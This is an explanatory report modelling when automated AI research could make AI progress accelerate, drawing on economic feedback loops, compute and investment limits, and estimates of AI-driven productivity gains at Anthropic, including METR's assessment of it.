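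In METR's latest tests, AI models did better at work that can be checked than at work that requires judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

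Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this is a weakness in narrow capabilities as the paper defines them. The abilities now advancing fastest seem to be those whose results can be checked, which include much of mathematics and programming but only part of an AI laboratory's work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen also answers no, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

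Cunningham and colleagues accept that their clean division is a simplification. Acceleration in checkable work would affect the economy, since software is valuable in itself, but the effects would be very uneven. Long-standing mathematical problems might be solved and computational chemistry might yield new materials, while less self-contained fields barely changed. Because of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, explosive progress in only a few fields might hardly show up in economic statistics.

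### Whether narrow gains would spill over

A narrow system used only to raise benchmark scores might remove its own limits by discovering how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to update a model's parameters while people use it. Cunningham and colleagues think such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. A model that learned on the job could pick up a company's methods from a few weeks of work, as a new employee does, without a large dataset or an automatic test for every task.

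But they suggest that agents good at concrete, measurable improvements may stay worse at major breakthroughs of this kind. In the orchard analogy, the method might be a high apple. A narrow acceleration could then stop because the agents run out of improvements within their reach before they find the method that would broaden it.

An agent can easily test a new learning method on a small scale by training two small models on the same limited data, one with the new method and one with the old, and comparing the results. The search for better learning methods therefore suits narrow systems better than most deep research does. It would be much harder to check that the advantage holds in a frontier model, or in a job where months pass before anyone knows whether the work was good.

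## How revenue and shared discoveries feed back into progress

An AI model that is useful outside the laboratory earns money, which its developer can spend on more chips and data to train a better one. The core feedback loop leaves this out because it holds compute and data fixed. In their fullest model, Cunningham and colleagues let both grow with economic output, Y, and hold only human labor fixed.

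Revenue pays for training compute (T) and data (D), which make the next model more capable. It also pays for experimental compute (E) and inference compute (K), which help researchers find better algorithms.

### One company's revenue and a nation's output

Y can be the revenue of a single AI company or a country's GDP. Suppose a company releases a better model in January and its customers are paying 30 percent more by June. The company can use the extra revenue to rent more chips almost immediately, and one buyer's extra demand hardly changes the price of chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

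The loop through GDP takes longer. Hospitals, banks and factories have to find uses for a new model and reorganize their work before output rises. If demand for chips then rises across the economy, meeting it requires new chip factories and power stations. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their main calibration partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

The effect on GDP has also been hard to find so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

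A slow feedback loop can still be strong. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* put the chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgments, but their order makes sense because discoveries get harder to make, while a company that has built one chip factory can build another like it.

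### The condition with money included

With the economic loops added, progress accelerates if three parts add up to more than 1:

- Core loop: ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]
- Money spent on training compute and data: ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
- Money spent on research compute: ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]

The new elasticity ε(Y,C) measures how much output rises when capabilities rise by 1 percent. If it is zero, only the core loop remains, and the condition is the same as before. The formula assumes that neither the self-feedback loop nor spending on training compute and data is strong enough to cause acceleration by itself.

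Suppose the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4 and the core loop's strength is 0.3. A 1 percent rise in capabilities raises revenue by 0.3 percent. Capabilities rise by 1 percent when training compute and data both rise by 1 percent, or when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. A 1 percent rise in both kinds of research compute raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 percent.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
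|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Training compute and data | 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |
| Research compute | 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

The core loop reaches only half the threshold, but the company's progress accelerates because it can keep buying chips and data.

### The eigenvalue test

The condition is a special case of a test that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived for whole economies. When algorithms are the only thing that accumulates, it is enough to ask whether a 1 percent improvement in them raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 percent. Now compute and data accumulate too, and each stock affects how fast the others grow. The test collects these effects in a grid of elasticities called the feedback matrix. In the illustration, compute and data can be treated as one stock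 because revenue pays for both in the same way:

| | If algorithms improve by 1% | If compute and data rise by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries per year rise by | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Purchases of compute and data per year rise by | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The next step is to find a combination of increases in algorithms, compute and data that raises discoveries and purchases in the same proportions. Here, if algorithms improve by 1 percent and compute and data rise by 0.41 percent, discoveries rise by 1.03 percent and purchases by 0.42 percent, both about 1.03 times the increase in the corresponding stock. This multiplier is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, and progress accelerates if it exceeds 1.

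A multiplier so close to 1 produces very little acceleration. Suppose algorithms improve by 50 percent a year while compute and data grow by 20 percent. Capabilities then grow by 70 percent and revenue by 21 percent. Purchases of compute and data also grow by 21 percent, slightly faster than the existing stock, so the stock's growth rate rises slowly. With continuous compounding, the growth rate of algorithms takes nine years to rise from 50 to 55 percent, and the model reaches infinity only after a century.

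### How much automation an explosion would need

Davidson and colleagues model an economy with several sectors, including software and computer hardware research, where discoveries in one sector can make research in another more productive. AI takes over a share of the tasks people do in each sector. Investment can then add more AI workers, whereas the number of people is limited.

Reinvestment alone would not make such an economy explode, so better technology has to supply the rest of the feedback. Suppose wages take 60 percent of income and capital takes 40 percent, so a 1 percent rise in capital raises output by 0.4 percent. If AI takes over 13 percent of people's tasks, that 0.4 percent rises only to about 0.48 percent, because capital now does 13 percent of what labor did.

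*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, calibrates its model with labor's share of income, the rate at which research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI can do. The returns to research come from Bloom and colleagues' data and from the 2024 estimates of progress in language models. In the model, automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than research elsewhere. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere make output infinite within six years.

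The 13 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under that assumption, each doubling of AI workers raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human work becomes. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the tasks left to people would become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The speed of automation is then as important as its current level, so the 13 percent is best treated as a minimum. They also warn that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

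### Whether investment can keep up

Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output. The illustration's conclusion depends on this assumption. If a 1 percent rise in revenue raised that spending by only 0.9 percent, the two economic parts would shrink by a tenth, and the total would fall from 1.05 to 0.995.

AI companies' spending is not currently tied closely to their revenue, because investors provide much of the money. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private credit to cover the difference.

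Outside finance can strengthen the loop for a while. If a better model persuades investors to double a laboratory's budget, the laboratory can buy chips before its customers have paid for them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reading Y as this budget, so ε(Y,C) would partly measure investors' expectations. But those expectations can fall quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment if it doesn't produce revenue, leaving progress more dependent on better algorithms.

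Investors may also want to see results before paying for the next expansion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they would rather increase compute tenfold at a time than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. If each stage takes longer to build than the last, investors wait longer for results, and compute grows more slowly.

Developers may also underinvest because they receive only part of the value they create. Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, has optional extensions for this effect and for uncertainty about returns. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* says that GATE's default prediction of 23 percent economic growth in 2027 was far too aggressive.

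Even a company with plenty of money needs power and a site for its chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and he considers power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. If power, transmission lines or sites are scarce, some of the extra spending raises their price instead of adding compute. Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion of canceled American data center projects over three years, which is less than 1 percent of the $10.3 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to cost between 2025 and 2032.

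The effect of an infrastructure shortage would depend on how much spare capacity there is. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a hypothetical example in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and the available compute grows by 25 percent a year. Software alone would get from AGI to superintelligence in about 12 years. If the world has eight times the compute it needs when AGI arrives, hardware causes no delay. If it has only twice as much, compute takes nearly 16 years to catch up.

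### Running out of GDP

Over a longer period, the size of the economy limits spending. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025. If such spending started at 2.5 percent of GDP and kept growing at that pace while GDP grew by 5 percent a year, it would exceed GDP in less than five years. Basil Halperin calls this problem "running out of GDP" in a forthcoming paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

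Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year, a larger share of the American economy than the railroad or highway booms, but the projection still implies that spending growth will slow. Subtracting the five companies' 2025 and 2026 spending from the projected total leaves about $1.5 trillion a year for the following six years, less than double the 2026 figure. The comparison is rough because the companies also invest abroad and in other things. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* likewise expects growth in compute to fall below its recent rate of fivefold a year within about two years, and suspects that it already has.

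Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute could affect AI progress. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Their model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so a compute slowdown affects both training and the discovery of better algorithms. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

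When the model is applied to an OpenAI forecast in which compute growth slows from about 2028, agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents have to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. These projections date from November 2025, and METR has since found much faster progress at Anthropic. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot make up for the missing compute, so it cannot be used to test whether they would.

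The argument about GDP would be weaker if AI made the economy grow fast enough to pay for AI's own expansion, and Davidson and colleagues model how this might happen. But compute spending is more than doubling every year, and the surveyed executives expect only small gains in productivity. Unless those gains become much larger soon, growth in spending will have to slow before the wider economy can catch up.

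### When laboratories learn from one another

A laboratory also benefits from discoveries it did not pay for. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and use the same software, so an improvement at one laboratory can speed up work at another. Burtsev's model describes when this sharing makes progress self-amplifying.

Burtsev calculates a "recursive reproduction number" for a single laboratory, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3 percent, but only half of that gain survives testing and reaches the next model. The same improvement uses up easy ideas, which lowers productivity by 2 percent. The reproduction number is then 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. Because this is below 1, the improvement's effect fades over time.

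With several laboratories, the calculation also includes how much each gains from the others. Suppose there are three, and each has a reproduction number of 0.6 by itself. If one makes an improvement worth 1 unit, its effects shrink to 0.6 units in the next round, then 0.36, then 0.22. But if each unit of improvement at one laboratory also gives the other two 0.25 units each, the total is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 units after one round and 1.21 after two, so the group is self-amplifying even though no laboratory is by itself. For unequal laboratories, Burtsev uses the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of gains, the same kind of test that Davidson and colleagues apply to sectors of the economy.

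Burtsev then simulates three ways of organizing AI research:

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before improvements feed back | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, even though it has the least research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose all the parameters for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The scenarios also differ in how strong each laboratory's own feedback is, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in speed comes from openness.

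The model probably overstates the benefits of sharing in one respect, because it assumes that each laboratory's research gets harder only as its own capability advances. In reality, laboratories often look for the same ideas, so a discovery at one leaves fewer for the others to find. If two companies independently discover the same way to halve training costs, sharing it gives neither of them anything new.

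Shared discoveries also make this feedback harder to measure. A study of one company could find feedback too weak to accelerate progress even if feedback across the industry was strong enough. Estimates for a whole field, such as Erdil and colleagues' figure for computer vision, already include much of the benefit of sharing, so adding a separate allowance for it would count those gains twice.

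## What current measurements put into the model

The worked examples so far used invented elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues used published measurements for their rough calibration, which puts today's feedback below the threshold. That result covers only the feedback from better algorithms and leaves out the loops through revenue and GDP.

To make the condition measurable, they assume that better AI speeds up discovery only by adding to research effort (R), the combination of labor and experimental compute. The condition becomes

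return to research × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The return to research, ε(Ȧ,R) / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)], is Eth and Davidson's r, or λ/β in Jones's model. The elasticity ε(R,C) measures how much a laboratory's research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and ε(C,A) measures how much that capability increases as algorithms improve.

### The return to research

When algorithms improve at a steady pace, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. The return to research then equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

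The figure for algorithms comes from the 2024 study of pretraining by Ho and colleagues. Research effort is harder to add up, because people and chips have no common unit. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. Headcounts at frontier laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. The exact weights make little difference. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that staff account for a third of training costs. If staff make up the same share of research spending and their number only doubles each year, research effort still grows 2.8-fold a year.

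Differences in what the figures cover matter more. Ho and colleagues studied 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures start in 2022. The world's stock of chips may not track the experiments at any one laboratory. The method also assumes steady progress, so it becomes less reliable when AI starts to speed up research. It was similarly misleading for Stockfish.

The calculation also ignores the growth of AI labor, which should count toward the growth of research effort. Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute has risen 100-fold, which is evidence that its researchers now use agents heavily. Cunningham and colleagues leave this labor out because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the inference costs, and they suspect it is still a small part of spending.

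Inference could matter even if it is a small share of research spending. If it averaged 5 percent of spending in a year when it grew 100-fold and everything else tripled, research effort would grow about 3.6-fold, and the return to research would fall from 1 to 0.86. OpenAI's figure also measures how much computation the agents used, which may be a poor guide to what they discovered.

### Capability on the ECI scale

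Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which lets researchers compare models evaluated on different tests. Because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, they define C as e^ECI. This makes ε(C,A) the number of ECI points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of compute.

Epoch AI's data give a slope of about 6.5. Doubling training compute adds 4.5 points, a tenfold increase adds 15, and gaining a single point takes roughly 15 percent more compute. The choice of scale does not affect the final answer, because stretching the scale would raise ε(C,A) and lower ε(R,C) by the same factor.

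The slope describes compute. Applying it to algorithms assumes that the two simply multiply, but the gains from algorithms depend on scale, which undermines that assumption. Outsiders also have only uncertain estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024. Even so, the slope is the best-measured number in the calibration.

With a return of 1 and a slope of 6.5, the condition is

ε(R,C) > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

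Each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. To gain a point from algorithms alone, a laboratory has to make them about 15 percent more efficient, which makes the next improvement harder to find. The more capable model has to add enough research effort to offset that added difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

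### The number nobody has measured

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on ε(R,C), so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's experience. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher, and Anthropic staff have reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added

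ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent, well short of 15.

The two parts of this estimate come from different models, because the staff rated Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The estimate is also an average over the whole period, so the current value could already be above 15 percent if the early points added little and the latest ones a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think the value is rising, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

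One suggested way to estimate ε(R,C) is from spending. If a laboratory's AI labor is C^γ × K, where K is inference compute, then ε(R,C) equals γ times inference's share of research spending. Studies from 2023 imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 on the ECI scale, so one ECI point is worth as much as 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues don't compare these values with the threshold, but doing so shows that with a γ of 0.3, inference would have to account for 51 percent of all research spending for progress to accelerate. With a γ of 0.15, the share would have to exceed 100 percent, which is impossible. These figures make acceleration look distant, but the estimates of γ are old and come from separate studies of different tasks. The formula also assumes that enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

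### Why reported productivity is a poor stand-in

The fourfold gain comes from a poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

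Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. According to the essay, a gain this large is very unlikely.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In METR's randomized trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by about 20 percent. The models in that trial were much weaker than today's, and METR could not run a later trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI.

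The newer evidence comes mostly from surveys. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. The survey used the same wording to ask about different dates, and respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The trend may be more reliable than the levels. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and respondents to such surveys are often poorly calibrated.

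Speed and value differ partly because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth the effort before. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives the example of colleagues redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. Such work may be 20 times faster with AI but still contribute little.

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as before they had coding agents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and coding and other work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, then each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

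This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. The gain is 2.75 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 2.91 if it is 2. When code and other work are complements, extra code is worth less, so researchers would shift time away from coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times faster, which would free a lot of time for other work.

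Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Its weak point is that code written with AI may be longer than it needs to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate drops to about 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

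Research effort includes experimental compute as well as labor, so even a perfect measure of researchers' output would overstate the gain in research effort. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress depends on labor to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.83-fold gain in labor makes research only 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

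### How easily the result changes

Cunningham and colleagues publish a single calibration. The next two tables, which are not from their paper, repeat the calculation with other estimates. In the first, research effort still triples every year and the slope is still 6.5, but the rate of algorithmic improvement varies.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Threshold for ε(R,C) |
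|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining at small scale) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 times (pretraining, the paper's choice) | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.10 | 0.07 |

The last row uses Ho's 2026 estimate, which covers both pretraining and the techniques applied after it. It lowers the threshold to 0.07, below the estimate of 0.09, so the same calculation would show self-sustaining acceleration already under way. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress is right, and these estimates differ widely.

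The second table changes the other side of the comparison by applying Greenblatt's formula to three estimates of how much AI helps workers and spreading each gain over 16 ECI points.

| Estimated gain in workers' output | Gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1 times | 0.05 |
| 2.83 times (Kwa's estimate from code) | 1.8 times | 0.04 |
| 2 times (top of the range in METR's survey) | 1.5 times | 0.02 |

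All three figures are below even the lowest threshold. The calibration points to acceleration only if algorithms improve tenfold a year and the staff's fourfold gain applies to research effort as a whole. But Greenblatt's exponents are a rough judgment, and the three figures are averages that could hide a much larger recent effect.

### What Claude does on its own

Anthropic has also published figures on how much of the work its models can do, which are relevant to the same missing number. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

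With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it measures a narrow capability. Nobody knows how much a laboratory's research effort rises when its model gets better at this test.

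Anthropic also tested judgment, using 129 research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. The results show improvement between models on a kind of work otherwise done by people, but they don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

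In another experiment, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Comparing costs would be more useful for the calibration than comparing percentages, because the return to research depends on what each dollar of effort achieves.

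### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR measured whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

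The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

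METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup but thought other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Mowshowitz observes that with released models alone, one could argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from a single jump at Mythos Preview. Results from unreleased models rule that out. The size of the jump is hard to measure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts it into a rise in time horizon from about 12 hours to 87, while METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

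Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

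Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about this level. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that crossing it requires Anthropic to be making progress twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)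 calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### What the assessment adds to the calibration

METR measured the growth of capabilities, C, while Anthropic was adding staff and chips. Its result allows a rough estimate of how much faster algorithms are improving, but it cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing.

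By the paper's figures, ECI rises about 17 points a year, with about 7 coming from a tripling of algorithmic efficiency and about 10 from a 4.5-fold increase in training compute. If the total rises 1.9-fold, to 32, and compute still adds 10, algorithms have to add 22. Algorithmic progress would then be about three times as fast, a bigger change than METR's headline figure.

AI caused only part of this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, algorithms are improving about 2.7 times as fast because of AI. If research effort rose by the same factor over 16 ECI points, each point added about 0.06. Reaching the threshold of 0.15 would require the whole gain to have come within about the last six points. The gain was probably concentrated in recent models, since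 METR thinks AI mattered less in late 2025, but the published evidence is not enough to tell how concentrated it was. The calculation is also rough because it applies Epoch AI's slope to Anthropic's index.

### Naam's skeptical reading

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in September that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he sees no runaway acceleration in the measured trends. He argues that laboratories need exponentially more resources just to maintain the current pace, and on this view better AI may be one of the inputs they need to do so.

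With the paper's threshold of 0.15, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would mean each ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. Over 16 points, AI would have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The paper's own estimate is less pessimistic, falling short by a factor of less than two, but it treats the staff's fourfold gain as a gain in research effort. After conversion with Greenblatt's formula, the estimates in the second table fall short by factors of about 3 to 6, so Naam's range is a reasonable reading of the averages.

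The case against him rests mostly on what has changed since he wrote his essay. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, used data he did not have and found acceleration where he had seen none. Lifland and colleagues argue that each ECI point must now add more to research than earlier points did. The speedup surprised them too, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of one so large by November.

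Lifland and colleagues calculate that if the extra gain per point keeps growing linearly, AI will reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" between July and December 2027. At that level, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecast extends a trend that may be only a year old, and one version relies on self-reported productivity. Lifland and colleagues also published it quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

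METR's result is strong evidence that progress has accelerated, at least at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against Naam's main argument, because the company's resources were growing the whole time. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Like Cunningham and colleagues, he concludes that the debate needs better data.

### The data that laboratories could publish

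Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think AI companies could measure and share.

| Part of the model | Data requested |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute for models released since 2024 |
| Growth of research effort | Staff by role and seniority; spending on experiments and on inference for research; total R&D spending, with an index of input prices |
| Effect of capability on research effort | Randomized trials of more capable models; agents' results on real training problems; the share of technical advances that AI produces |
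| Effect of algorithms on capability | Algorithmic efficiency measured at several scales; compute used after pretraining |
| Economic loops | Spending on data; revenue over time; how the cost of raising money changes as models improve |

The randomized trials would fill the largest gap. Most productivity studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, but ε(R,C) depends on what a better model adds for someone who already has a good one. A trial would have to give some researchers the new model and others its predecessor. METR's pilot study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 has this design, but it covered only eight hours of work on a single task. A laboratory could run a longer version whenever it finishes a model by giving randomly chosen teams access a few weeks before everyone else.

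Inference spending would be easier to report, since a company needs only its own accounts. Combined with an up-to-date estimate of γ, it would give a value for ε(R,C) that does not depend on self-reported productivity.

Some of the requested data already exist, such as the figures Anthropic gave METR on headcount and on the training compute used in each area of research. Companies may still refuse to publish such figures, because a breakdown of research spending would show competitors which methods a laboratory considers promising. Totals published a year late would reveal less to competitors and still help estimate the return to research.

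## What a player can learn from the game

Current measurements don't settle the most important elasticities, so anyone who builds a game about RSI has to choose values for them. Paradigm chose its values for teaching and offers no forecast. A player who finishes a run has seen the models under one set of values. Some of the results would occur under almost any values, while others depend on Paradigm's choices.

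### What survives a change of parameters

A player cannot rely on the game's dates. The table below compares the invented laboratory from earlier, whose efficiency initially grows at 50 percent a year, compounded continuously, with a second one that starts at half that rate.

| Total elasticity | Years to a thousandfold gain, starting at 50% a year | Starting at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 60 |
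| 0.9 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 28 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 7.5 | 15 |

If AGI required a thousandfold gain, it could arrive after 7.5 years or after 60, depending on two numbers that nobody knows well. The second column affects only the timescale. With a total elasticity of 1.1, each tenfold gain takes about 80 percent as long as the one before, whether the first took four years or eight. A designer can therefore shorten a run to an evening without changing whether the laboratory accelerates. Changing the elasticity matters more, because it can turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

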